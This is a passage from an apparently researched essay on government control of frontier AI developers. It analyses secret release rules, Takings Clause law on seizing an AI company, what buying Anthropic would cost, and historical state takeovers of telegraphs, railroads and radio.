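In 2026 the rules themselves are secret. The administration finished its framework for early access at the beginning of August and chose not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that White House staff reviewed the text with some companies, while uninvited companies did not know what it contained. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit that the campaign group Protect Democracy filed in September to obtain information about the framework. More than two months after the administration finished it, Conner (2026), in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models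 the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Defenders of control without ownership can reply that governments often improvise first and legislate later, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project. A law on frontier AI could follow the improvised controls, and some critics of those controls want one. Conner would give the President temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law. These critics object to how the administration exercised control, but they still want it to have control, and they are not asking it to buy the companies.

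The wartime comparison is limited, though, because Roosevelt's officials were hiding the bomb project from enemies, while the rules on AI releases apply to companies that sell to the public in peacetime. It is hard to see why the procedure for approving a model must be secret, even if the hacking tests must be.

### Favouritism

A statute would do less about favouritism. Any official who can delay a product worth billions of dollars has leverage over the company that makes it. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that an administration could use this leverage to extract concessions that begin as safety measures and end as limits on speech. Conner imagines a government that approves early access for the Republican National Committee before an election and refuses it to the Democrats, or delays a model to help a rival company in which the President's family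 has invested. Outsiders might never find out about such favouritism if the rules were secret.

Judge Lin's finding of retaliation is the best evidence that this danger is more than hypothetical, but the appeals court rejected the same charge in the parallel case. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, wrote that people had wondered since June 12 whether the government was singling out Anthropic. Two weeks later, the government held back a model from OpenAI, which was on much better terms with the administration. It still treated the two companies differently, sending OpenAI a request before release and Anthropic an order after release. This could reflect favouritism, or only that Fable was already on sale.

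State ownership would not remove the danger. A government that owned the companies could give them instructions instead of having to extract concessions. It would also have removed the people best placed to resist, because managers of a state-owned laboratory would be in no position to sue their owner. Anthropic could take the Pentagon to court because it had its own lawyers, revenue and shareholders, and it won part of its case.

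This protection is slow, however. Anthropic waited more than five months after the designation for Lin's ruling. An 18-day suspension is likely to end before a court rules, and a company may have lost customers by then. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns that until Congress acts, American developers' flagship products "can be suspended with little warning".

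Another complaint is that control without ownership gives the public neither the shares that a takeover would bring nor clear rules that it can read. The lack of shares matters mainly to people who want the public to have part of the profits, which a government could pursue separately through taxes or equity stakes. The lack of clear rules harms everyone, including the companies.

### China's approach

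China's government could seize an AI company more easily than the American government could, but it has mostly chosen not to. The Cairo Review calls its approach "state steering". Officials conduct security reviews, allocate computing power, direct state-owned firms to buy from AI companies or work with them, give guidance through Communist Party channels, and require companies to register their models. This lets the companies keep private owners, foreign users and researchers who might leave a state enterprise. The essay therefore concludes that China may be further from formal nationalization than many American analysts assume, though closer than the United States to having companies do what the state wants. This supports the argument for control without ownership, since a government with few legal or ideological obstacles to a takeover still prefers to steer. But such control can go far,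 as private ownership has not stopped China's government from deciding which AI products its citizens may use and what those products may tell them.

### What approval of releases leaves out

No American approval system can recall a model whose weights are already public. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) makes this point, and adds that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The White House framework explicitly leaves open models alone once their developers have released them, according to *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026). Each sudden suspension of an American model also gives foreign customers a reason to switch to a Chinese open-weight model that Washington cannot turn off. A nationalized American company would have no more power over those models than a private one, so both approaches share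 this limit.

Approval of releases also comes late in a model's development. In August officials reportedly encouraged companies to share models that were close to public release, rather than early versions. But Noah Smith worried that a company might use a very powerful model for its own purposes, which it could do without releasing the model. The letter of June 12 restricted Anthropic's internal use of Mythos only by barring foreign employees, so its American staff could have kept using it. Resident inspectors or compulsory reports on training runs could address this worry, but the June order provides for neither.

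## Whether the government could lawfully take an AI company, and what it would owe

American officials have so far held back AI models and cut one company out of military contracts without owning any AI developer outright. To take one over against its shareholders' wishes, the government would need the legal power to do so and the money to pay for it. If the shareholders sue and a judge finds that officials lacked that power, the judge can make them give the company back. If the only fault is a low price, the judge will normally let the takeover stand and order the government to pay more.

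The duty to pay comes from the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation". The clause sets few limits on what the government can take. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, lists land, copyrights, patents and corporate stock as property that can be taken. The "public use" requirement is also a weak limit. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005) the Supreme Court let a city take people's houses for a redevelopment scheme, so a court would be unlikely to reject national defence as a reason for taking an AI laboratory. The clause does not determine which part of the government may decide to take property, and the leading case on that question concerns steel.

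### The steel seizure of 1952

On April 8, 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Steelworkers were hours away from a strike over pay, and Truman feared that the army would run short of weapons. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the government. The shareholders kept their shares, so Truman had taken control of the mills without nationalizing the companies.

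The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled for them by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a President's power to order such a seizure must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No act of Congress authorised the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to let the government seize plants to prevent strikes. The government relied on the President's power as commander in chief, but Black wrote that this power did not extend to taking private property to keep a labour dispute from stopping production.

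The government could still have taken the steel mills lawfully after the ruling, because Black thought it beyond question that Congress could authorise the taking of private property for public use. If Congress had passed a law in April 1952 telling Truman to seize the mills and pay for them, the companies could have disputed little except the amount.

Lawyers now rely most on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential acts by what Congress had said about them. A President's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the act, weakest when the act goes against Congress's will, and uncertain when Congress has been silent. A President who seized an AI company by order would argue that Congress has been silent, since no law mentions seizing AI companies. The company would reply that Congress has passed several laws on seizing industry, repealed the broadest, and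 attached conditions to the rest. The company probably has the better argument. But some of the justices who voted against Truman left room for a President to act alone in a grave enough emergency, and an AI model attacking hospitals would be a stronger justification than the pay dispute in Truman's case.

Winning in court might also help an AI company less than it helped the steel companies. Truman gave the mills back unchanged. If officials held an AI laboratory for eight weeks, as long as the steel case lasted, they could copy the model weights. A court could order them to delete the copies, but the company would have trouble checking that they had.

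### What the statutes allow now

Two statutes in force in 1952 let the President seize property, and Truman's lawyers admitted that he had not met the conditions of either. One, the *Defense Production Act of 1950*, authorised the government to requisition materials and facilities and to have its own orders filled first. The requisition power, in Title II, ended in 1953 (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Production Act*). The parts still in force cover compulsory orders, financial incentives such as loans and purchases, and general matters such as information gathering (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). People who want to nationalize AI companies under the Act are therefore relying on a power it no longer contains.

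Most of the remaining powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026, but a clause in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the date to December 11. The President signed the funding law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A House bill would renew the Act for five years but allow compulsory orders only in declared emergencies.

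The compulsory orders come closest to a seizure. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes the routine power to put government orders first from two broader powers. The President can require a company to accept a contract, and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for national defence. On a broad reading of the allocation power, he could assign a data centre's computers to the military for as long as he liked. But Presidents have hardly used that power since the Korean War, and nobody knows how broadly courts would interpret it. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have a reasonable argument for obtaining an existing model without the company's usual restrictions on its use, and a weaker one for making the company retrain it.

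The second statute from 1952 is still in force. It began as part of the 1948 selective service law, which also set up the peacetime draft, and is now *Utilization of industry*, section 3816 of title 50 of the U.S. Code. Congress passed a similar law for wartime, *Industrial mobilization*, which is section 4882 of title 10.

| Power | When the President can use it | What the government gets | What it owes |
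|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | When he finds it necessary for national defence | Priority for its orders; allocation of materials, services and facilities | Payment for what it orders |
| Section 3816 | When a company fails to fill a compulsory order for military or atomic goods | Possession of the plant | A fair rental |
| Section 4882 | The same kind of failure, in war or when war is imminent | Possession of the plant | A fair rental |

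The President can use Section 3816 even in peacetime. It covers orders for "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces or the Atomic Energy Commission. The law still names the Commission, although Congress abolished it in the 1970s. If the company refuses, fills the order late or supplies the wrong quality, the President can take immediate possession of its plant and run it. Anyone who wilfully refuses can also go to prison for up to three years.

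This law fits a quarrel between the Pentagon and an AI company better than it fitted the steel dispute. The steelmakers were fighting with their workers over wages and had not refused a military order, so Truman could not use the law, even though it had a special clause on steel. An AI company that refused to supply a model on the military's terms would be doing roughly what the law was written to punish.

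The law would be difficult to use, though. It applies to articles, and a model that customers reach over the internet looks more like a service. Congress must have authorised the purchase exclusively for the armed forces, whereas the leading models are general products. The law also covers only the company's own plants, and Anthropic relies on rented computers, so the President would need to place orders with the cloud companies too.

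The President can avoid a delay by keeping an order to $25 million or less. That is an eighth of the value of Anthropic's 2025 contract with the Pentagon, but if a company refused to fill an order that small, the government could still take possession of its plant. For a larger order, the President must notify the armed services committees and wait for 60 days of a congressional session. The law also lets either house disapprove the order during that time, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot give one house a veto of this kind, so probably only the notice and the wait survive.

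Seizure under these laws amounts to a lease. The government operates the plant to make what it ordered and pays rent, but has no claim to the company's shares or other products. A permanent government monopoly like the one created in 1946 would need a new law.

### When a rule or a tax becomes a taking

The government could also try to avoid paying by calling its action something other than a taking. Courts are strictest when officials take possession or title. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), raisin growers won compensation for the part of their crop that the government had claimed under a price-support program. The amount of property taken makes no difference in such cases. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter*, the Supreme Court found a taking where New York made a landlord accept a cable company's equipment on a small part of her roof.

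That case matters to Senator Sanders's plan to collect half of AI companies' equity as a tax. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) argues that the plan is a taking of property, whatever its sponsors call it, because it takes the shares themselves and aims to control the companies. Otherwise, the government could take a house by calling the seizure a tax payable in land. This argument is persuasive about shares handed over in kind, but the Supreme Court has repeatedly said that taxes are not takings. A tax payable in cash might fare better, though opponents would then argue that the Constitution requires Congress to divide a tax on wealth among the states by population. Sanders's office valued the fund at about $7 trillion, and the government would owe roughly that amount for the shares if a court called the tax a taking.

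Rules that leave the property with its owner rarely count as takings. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) describes how courts decide. A rule that removes all economically beneficial use of a property is automatically a taking. For anything less, courts apply a test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. City of New York* (1978), which owners usually lose. Courts consider how much value the owner lost, whether the rule upset the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and how closely the government's action resembles an ordinary seizure.

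An 18-day suspension like the one the Commerce Department imposed on Fable 5 would almost certainly not qualify as a taking. In 2002 the Supreme Court refused to treat a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe as an automatic taking. A permanent ban on releasing a model is harder to judge because it depends on what counts as the property. The owner may have lost everything if the property is that one model, but the loss may be a few percent if it is the whole company, which can still sell its older models. In land cases the Court compares the loss with the owner's whole parcel, which would favour the government here.

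The government is on still safer legal ground if the owner can avoid a ban by selling. In 2024 Congress told the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok or see it banned in the United States. *TakeTok*, an article for the University of Chicago Legal Forum, recounts TikTok's argument that this was a taking. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the argument in December 2024, partly because ByteDance could still sell. Congress could presumably order the owners of an AI company to sell to a buyer it trusted, and the buyer would pay instead of the Treasury.

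### Model weights as property

If officials copied Anthropic's weights but otherwise left the company alone, it would still have its models, staff and customers, and it is not obvious that the government would have taken anything.

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) is probably the precedent for what the government would owe an AI company if it took the company's trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data to register its pesticides, and the agency wanted to use the data in approving competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be private property under the Takings Clause, and that the government would have to pay for using data Monsanto had submitted while the law guaranteed its secrecy.

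Trade secrecy matters more to AI companies than to most others. Copyright protects what people write, but a mathematical training process produces a model's weights. Patents cover only inventions that can be defined precisely, while most AI progress comes from better data, more computing power and know-how. Musser points out that this often leaves trade secret law as a model's only protection, which ends once the secret becomes public. In 1946 Congress could list the patents it was revoking and let their owners apply for payment, but an AI company's most valuable property is not on any public register.

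The government would therefore owe very different amounts depending on what it did with its copy. Publishing the weights would destroy the secret and most of the model's commercial value. If the National Security Agency used the copy on a classified network, the company would lose little except the government's own business. If the government ran a public service that competed with the company, the loss would fall somewhere in between.

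Under *Monsanto*, Congress could also reduce what the government would owe in future. The company lost its claim for data it submitted after the law stopped promising secrecy, because it knew the terms. Congress could therefore require a licence for frontier models and state in advance that the government may use whatever a licensee submits. Musser notes that scholars disagree about whether this would work, because other decisions forbid the government from requiring people to give up a constitutional right to get a permit. The licence requirement would not reduce what the government owes for models that companies have already trained.

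Emergencies are another exception. In December 1941 the American army blew up oil terminals in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese. It paid the companies for their oil and transport equipment but not for the terminals, and in *United States v. Caltex* (1952) the Supreme Court agreed that the government owed nothing for the terminals. Officials who destroyed a dangerous model to stop it from escaping, or to keep an enemy from stealing it, could cite this case, but it would not help them if they kept the model and used it.

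### How courts set the price

Just compensation normally means fair market value, which is what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller in cash on the date of the taking. Courts measure what the owner lost rather than what the government gained, so the company would not be owed more if the government used a seized model to win a war.

The government also does not have to pay for value that its own need created. During the Second World War it requisitioned so many tugboats that their price rose, and then it requisitioned one from a man named Cors. In *United States v. Cors* (1949) the Supreme Court held that the government owed him the tug's market value, but not "the enhanced price which its demand alone has created".

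If a private company had owned Hanford, this rule would have made the bomb very cheap to nationalize, because much of the plant's value would have come from the government's own demand. The rule would save the government little on an AI company, since most of the company's customers are private. A court would mainly use it to exclude any rise in the share price caused by news that the government was about to buy.

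Congress cannot get around this by writing its own compensation formula. In the 1880s it authorised the purchase of a lock and dam on the Monongahela River from a private company, but excluded the company's right to collect tolls from the price. The Supreme Court struck this down in 1893 in *Monongahela Navigation Co. v. United States*, holding that courts, not Congress, decide what taken property is worth. The tolls made up most of the value. A law that paid Anthropic for its computers and other physical property but not for its expected subscription revenue would have the same defect.

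The government can owe more than rent for a temporary seizure. The Army took over a laundry in Omaha in 1942 and kept it for more than three years. The owner had no other plant, so its customers went elsewhere. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the owner could claim for lasting damage to its customer base as well as for the building and machines. Businesses that use Claude could switch to a competitor faster than the laundry's customers did, so an AI company seized for a few months could get its facilities back with hardly any customers.

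When the government takes part of a property, it generally must also compensate the owner for harm to the rest. This would matter most at Google. If the government took only DeepMind, it might pay more for the damage to the rest of the company than for the laboratory itself.

### The AIG takeover

The modern case closest to a takeover of an AI company is the rescue of the insurer AIG during the 2008 financial crisis. When AIG was days from bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve offered it an $85 billion loan on condition that the government receive almost 80 percent of its equity, and AIG's board accepted. The company recovered, and the government eventually sold its shares at a profit.

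Starr International, a large AIG shareholder controlled by the company's former chief executive, Maurice Greenberg, sued for tens of billions of dollars. In 2015 Judge Thomas Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims ruled that the Federal Reserve had broken the law, because Congress had let it charge interest on emergency loans but not demand equity. He awarded Starr nothing, however, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shareholders would probably have lost everything.

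In 2017 an appeals court threw out the finding of illegality as well. It held that the claim belonged to AIG, whose shares the government had diluted, not to individual shareholders. AIG's board had already decided not to sue. The appeals court did not rule on whether the Federal Reserve could demand equity, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

*Starr* supports Schneier and Sanders's idea of waiting until investors give up on an AI company. A government that rescues a failing company may owe its shareholders nothing, even if the rescue is unlawful. The case is much less useful for taking over a healthy company, whose board has no reason to accept such terms and whose shareholders can cite a market price. It also suggests that who can sue depends on how the government takes control. Each shareholder would have a claim if officials seized shares directly, but if they pressed the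 company to issue new shares to the government, as AIG did, only the company might be able to sue, and by then the government would have a large say in that decision.

### What Anthropic would cost

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 on November 19, 2026 and ended that day 17 percent higher, at a value of about $1.75 trillion. Its value at the offer price was therefore

$1.75 trillion ÷ 1.17 ≈ $1.496 trillion.

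The shares fell below $83 within a week, as Terrats (2026) reported in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, and then recovered. By December 4 they were about 45 percent above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), which gives

$1.496 trillion × 1.45 ≈ $2.17 trillion.

The table compares these values with federal revenue of about $5.2 trillion in fiscal year 2025 and with the Manhattan Project's cost of about $45 billion in today's money.

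| Valuation date | Price per share | Cost of all the shares | Part of a year's federal revenue | Number of Manhattan Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83 | $1.50 trillion | 29% | 33 |
| Close on November 19 | $97 | $1.75 trillion | 34% | 39 |
| December 4 | $120 | $2.17 trillion | 42% | 48 |

A government that took Anthropic on December 4 instead of at the close on November 19 would owe about $420 billion more, over nine times the cost of the Manhattan Project, even though the company had much the same models and staff on both days. Lawyers for the two sides would therefore have good reason to spend years arguing about the date of the taking.

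Both sides would dispute the market price. Anthropic sold 980 million of its roughly 18 billion shares, so trading in about 5 percent of the company sets the price for all of it. The shareholders would say that a buyer of a whole company usually pays a premium, often 20 to 40 percent. A 30 percent premium would add $650 billion to the bill on December 4. The government would say that the share price is new and volatile, so it overstates what anyone would pay for the other 95 percent.

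Congress has never given the executive branch anything close to the $2.17 trillion it would need to buy Anthropic at the December price. The Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion for all its Defense Production Act work in the 2027 fiscal year, which would buy 1.4 percent of the company. Congress would have to borrow the rest. At 4 percent, interest on the full $2.17 trillion would be about $87 billion a year, almost twice the total cost of the Manhattan Project, and that excludes any spending on data centres.

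These comparisons make the purchase look worse than it is in one respect. The money spent on the Manhattan Project was gone, but a government that bought Anthropic would own a company that earns revenue and could be resold. If the government kept the company open to customers and ran it well, the net cost might be small. If it closed the market, as Congress did in 1946, it would destroy most of what it had just paid for. For a monopoly, the government would also have to acquire OpenAI, which Stan valued at $850 billion, and the laboratories inside Google and Meta.

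### Taking only the controlling shares

Porcaro suggests that the government might not have to buy a whole company to control it. In his example, a company has 100 million shares at $2 each. Taking all of them would cost $200 million, but 51 percent would give the government control for $102 million. In many technology companies, an owner with less than half the shares has control. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta and has 61 percent of the votes. A non-profit with 26 percent of OpenAI appoints its whole board.

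Anthropic has gone further by separating control from ownership almost completely. A trust that the company set up to protect its public mission holds a single Class T share, which carries the right to appoint a majority of the board. The founders' company holds a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the votes. Neither share has a claim on Anthropic's profits. Whoever held both could choose every director and win every shareholder vote, so the government could gain control by taking only these two of the company's billions of shares.

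Porcaro thinks the government would owe something for these shares, because control of Anthropic has value, but perhaps far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation at which the company then hoped to sell shares. The other shareholders would keep theirs and might struggle to show a loss. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may put its stated purpose ahead of profit, and the company warned investors that the trust might act against their financial interests.

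The proposal depends on what two shares without dividends are worth, and the usual rules give different answers. A court that measures what the owners lost could award little, because the founders and the trust would lose influence but no income. The award could be enormous if the court instead uses the price a willing buyer would pay, since Google or Microsoft would surely pay a great deal to run Anthropic. Even 5 percent of the company's December value would be $108 billion. A court might also find that the shares have no market. In many technology companies, founders' shares lose their extra votes when someone else acquires them, and if Anthropic's shares have such a term, the government would need a law to override it.

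Porcaro acknowledges that shareholders would sue, engineers might leave, the share price would react, and judges might distrust such a novel manoeuvre. If the President acted alone, the steel case would apply to two shares as it did to the mills. None of the existing seizure laws covers shares, so this plan too would need an act of Congress. A Congress willing to authorize it could probably be persuaded to give the other shareholders some compensation.

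The more serious problem is that the discount depends on what the government does next. Porcaro observes that the remaining shareholders have a stronger claim if the government shuts the company down than if it runs the business much as before. A government that wanted to copy the 1946 monopoly would stop selling to the public. That would wipe out most of the value of the shares it had not bought, and their owners would demand compensation close to the full price. The discount is therefore largest for a government that wants to change very little about Anthropic, perhaps one that wants a veto over releases or military access without the company's restrictions.

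### What Congress and the courts have left open

Congress could remove the objection that defeated Truman by passing a short statute that names the companies or the kind of property and authorises the President to take it. According to an essay in The Cairo Review, a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence. The essay describes this as an early sign of contingency planning, but a reference in a draft bill gives the President no power to seize anything.

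Congress could also reduce disputes over compensation without fixing the amount. It could value the company as of a date before the takeover became public, and set up a board to make the first estimate, as it did for patents in 1946. In *Monsanto* the Supreme Court accepted a scheme that required companies to go to arbitration before they could go to court. Musser recommends something similar for AI, because judges are less likely to strike down a law that gives owners a way to claim payment.

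Other questions will probably stay open until someone litigates them. No court has decided whether a model is an "article" under the 1948 law, whether model weights are property in the way Monsanto's data was, or how to price a share that carries control and nothing else. The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act but chose not to, which avoided a ruling that would have clarified the next company's legal position.

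The government could take an AI company before paying its owners, because the Constitution does not require payment in advance if the owners have a reliable way to claim compensation. The Court of Federal Claims normally provides one. The government could therefore take a company under a valid law and still be disputing how much it owed when the company's models were obsolete.

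## What happened when states took control of technologies developed outside government

Britain bought its telegraph companies in 1870 and avoided years of litigation over most of the price by agreeing to generous terms in advance. The United States faced similar choices over the railroads and radio during the First World War. Later, the US government tried to control cryptography, the science of secret communication, after university researchers had begun publishing work on it. People outside government had done much or all of the work of developing these four technologies, so their origins are closer to those of frontier AI than the atomic bomb's are.

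### Britain buys the telegraphs

Private companies built Britain's inland telegraph network from the 1840s, while governments on the Continent built their own. By 1868 there were five major companies, and customers complained of errors, delays and high prices, according to BT's *private telegraph companies*. Most newspapers also wanted a change, because the companies controlled the supply of telegraphed news. Frank Scudamore, a Post Office official, led the campaign for the Post Office to buy the companies and argued that the service would pay for itself.

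The government first offered to pay the companies the capital that shareholders had put in, an amount for future growth in income as estimated by an arbitrator, and an extra sum because the sale was compulsory. The companies refused. According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament's debates, a minister said in July 1868 that the two sides had then agreed on "twenty years' purchase", or twenty times a year's net profit. The price was based on profit in the year ending June 30, 1868, so a company that had made £100,000 that year would receive £2 million.

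This formula rewarded owners for neglecting the network. The companies had cut maintenance and stopped expanding after the debate about nationalization began in 1866, and these savings accounted for part of the rise in their profits. Every pound a company did not spend on repairs in the final year added £20 to its price and left the Post Office with worse lines. According to Hansard, a speaker reminded Parliament in July 1869 that one critic had said the year before that the government should have used the ordinary compensation clause and let the normal process set the price. A price of twenty times net profit would give the owners of a loss-making AI company nothing, so a government would need another formula today. But if it announced any formula early, the owners would have time to raise the figure the formula used.

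Many telegraph lines ran beside railway tracks under agreements with the railway companies, and the government also forgot to include the price of the companies' rights in its cost estimates, according to *The Electric Telegraph Company is Nationalized*. The Electric Telegraph Company received twenty years' purchase of the profits from its whole system, including its lines on the Midland Railway. The Midland then claimed compensation for rights that would have returned to it when the agreement ended (Hansard, 1873). The Post Office could therefore end up paying two owners for the same future income.

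Benjamin Disraeli's government had first estimated the cost at £3–4 million, then raised the estimate to £6 million. In July 1869 Scientific American's *The Proposed Postal Telegraph* put the cost at £6.5 million. The government eventually issued nearly £11 million of stock to buy and extend the telegraph network. Scudamore had expected the extension to cost £300,000 at most, but it cost about £1.7 million.

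The service improved for people who sent telegrams. The Post Office charged a shilling for twenty words to anywhere in the country and opened many new offices, and the number of messages roughly tripled by the mid-1870s. But Scudamore had forecast that running costs would take 51 to 56 percent of revenue, and on average they took more than 92 percent. In the financial year 1900–01 the telegraphs lost £237,641 before interest, and the government paid another £294,860 in interest on the stock it had issued to buy the companies.

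Much of the loss was deliberate. Parliament wanted cheap telegrams and halved the minimum charge to sixpence in 1885, in effect subsidising the people and newspapers that used the service. The telephone also took customers. But the government had told Parliament that the service would support itself, and the results disillusioned the economist Stanley Jevons, who had favoured the purchase.

The state controlled Britain's telegraphs, and later its telephones, for more than a century. In 1869 Parliament gave the Post Office a monopoly of inland telegraphs. In 1880 a court ruled that a telephone was legally a telegraph, so the monopoly also covered telephones, which hardly anyone had foreseen in 1869. The Post Office licensed private telephone companies, bought their long-distance lines in the 1890s and took over the largest company in 1912. The inland telegram service ended in 1982, and in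 1984 the government sold most of British Telecom, the Post Office's successor in telecommunications.

### The US government rents the railroads

American railroads were privately owned when the United States entered the First World War, and by the end of 1917 freight cars were jammed around the eastern ports. An Army funding law of August 1916 authorised the President to take over transport in wartime, so President Woodrow Wilson had the statutory authority that Truman lacked when he seized the steel mills. Federal control began on December 28, 1917. According to *U.S. Government Seizes Railroads*, it covered about 360,000 miles of track and more than two million workers.

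The government rented the railroads, as Burns puts it in *United States Railroad Administration (USRA)*, without ever acquiring title to them. It suspended the antitrust laws so that it could run them as one system. *An Act To provide for the operation of transportation systems* (U.S. Congress, 1918) let the President guarantee each company a yearly return equal to its average net operating income over the three years ending June 30, 1917 (Financial History, 2024). A railroad that had earned $8 million, $10 million and $12 million in those years would get $10 million a year, regardless of how much traffic it carried.

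This rent was reasonable for an old industry whose income changed slowly, but it would be strange for an AI company, whose income three years ago may be a small fraction of what it is today. Some railroads still thought it was too low. The Western Pacific had carried a rival's diverted trains on light rails, which the extra traffic wore out. In April 1920 it claimed $14.3 million in damages, including lost income far above the $1.9 million that federal regulators had originally calculated (*USRA and Utah Railroads*).

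William McAdoo, the Treasury Secretary, ran the system with experienced railroad managers, whom he told to set aside loyalty to their own companies. He cut duplicate passenger trains and ordered 100,000 freight cars and 1,930 locomotives of standard designs. The jams cleared during 1918, but wages and prices rose faster than fares and freight charges. After paying the guaranteed returns, the government lost about $1.1 billion in 26 months. As with the British telegraphs, some of this loss resulted from a political choice, since officials could have charged shippers more.

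A month after the armistice, McAdoo asked Congress for another five years of federal control. He argued that the railroads needed large investments that private owners were unlikely to make (Sunday Magazine, *McAdoo Talks of the Railways*). The railroad unions wanted the government to buy the companies. Congress refused both requests. It had promised in the 1918 law to return the railroads within 21 months of a peace treaty, and it ended federal control on March 1, 1920 (U.S. Congress). It also guaranteed the owners' income for another six months. The agency that had run the railroads remained to settle accounts, and the government abolished it only in 1939 (National Archives, *Guide to Federal Records*).

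### The Navy tries to keep radio

In 1917 radio carried telegraph messages, mostly between ships and shore or across oceans. The main American operator, American Marconi, was a subsidiary of a British company. Federal Telegraph, a California firm, made transmitters under Danish patents. The Navy had its own stations but bought most of its equipment from such companies, and it often ordered more than they thought they could build. In 1913 it ordered a 100-kilowatt transmitter from Federal, whose engineers had not exceeded 30 kilowatts. Federal protested but took the contract, without guaranteeing that the transmitter would work. The transmitter worked, and by 1918 Federal was supplying ones ten times as powerful, according to Sturgeon's *Navy Contracts and Expansion at Federal During World War I*.

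In December 1916, before the United States entered the First World War, Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels recommended that Congress buy every commercial radio station within two years and license no new ones. He said that private stations interfered with each other and duplicated work, and that they had to be in government hands before the first sign of war. American Marconi objected that the government would compete with private companies while also setting their prices. The approach of war ended the congressional hearings without a vote, according to *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly*, by the Navy's historian, Howeth (1963).

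On April 7, 1917, the day after the United States declared war, the Navy took over the private stations it wanted and closed the rest. White's *Radio During World War One (1914-1919)* says private citizens could not legally keep even a working receiver. This control was temporary, like that of the railroads a few months later, but Daniels also used the war to obtain permanent title. In May 1918, after officers heard that British Marconi was trying to get Federal's patents, the Navy bought the patents and Federal's stations for $1.6 million, a price given in *Federal Telegraph Company*.

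The Navy also wanted the radio sets that American Marconi leased to merchant ships. Commander Stanford Hooper, who ran the Navy's radio division, persuaded the government's Shipping Board to buy them. American Marconi would sell only if the Navy also bought its coastal stations, so the Navy bought both for about $1.45 million on November 30, 1918, nineteen days after the armistice. Howeth's *Procurement and Installation of Radio Equipment During World War I* gives the official reason for the Navy's earlier work on the Board's ships as protecting military supplies, and the real motive as weakening Marconi and helping Daniels get his monopoly. This purchase and the earlier one together cost about $3 million, perhaps $65 million in today's money.

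The New York Herald's *Navy's Control of Radio a Big Factor in War* (1918) reported that the Navy now had 111 stations, up from 58, and owned all but 16 of the country's commercial shore stations. Daniels went back to Congress for a law to make the arrangement permanent. Navy officials argued that only a practical monopoly could prevent private messages from interfering with fleet communication and allow the country to carry out international radio agreements (*Radio Control By Government Urged in Bill*).

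Companies, equipment manufacturers and a club of radio amateurs testified against the bill. On the last day of hearings, the only witness in favour was a student from New Jersey, who thought government ownership would stimulate invention and treat inventors more fairly (*Witnesses Oppose Radio Control Bill*). Congressman George Edmonds was angrier about what the Navy had already done. He told Daniels that his committee had refused to approve the purchase of radio equipment, and that the Navy had then "utilized the government's money to purchase this wireless apparatus" without the consent of Congress. On January 16, 1919, the committee voted unanimously to set the bill aside and never took it up again.

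### Why radio is the closest counterpart to 1946

Daniels was in much the same position in December 1918 as supporters of an atomic monopoly were in 1946. In both cases a world war had just ended, a military department was running a new technology that it considered vital to national defence, and the government already owned most of the plant. Congress had to decide whether to keep this property and bar private firms from acquiring more. By then the radio bill mostly kept what the government already owned, since it would have forced the sale of only a few stations. If ownership at the time were all that mattered, Congress should have found the radio bill nearly as easy to pass as the 1946 Act.

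But the stations had belonged to private companies until a few months earlier, and Congress remembered this. American Marconi still had its managers, engineers and large transoceanic stations, and it wanted to go back into business. Shipping companies had been its customers. Thousands of amateurs also wanted their hobby back, though a change to the bill satisfied many of them. Atomic energy had no comparable group in 1946. Edmonds objected to the government owning the stations at all. A government that quietly bought AI companies' data centres during an emergency, and later asked Congress only to let it keep them, might face the same reaction.

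There are other explanations for the difference. Radio was less dangerous than the bomb, so Congress had less to fear from private owners in 1919 than in 1946. Daniels's party had also just lost the congressional elections, which Howeth thinks made government ownership almost hopeless. But the election cannot be the whole reason, because the new Congress had not yet met. Daniels's party still led the committee that unanimously rejected the bill, and the committee's chairman had sponsored it. The effect of the danger is harder to separate from the effect of who built the technology, because the bomb was both more frightening than radio and more completely the government's own work.

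### RCA as a substitute for public ownership

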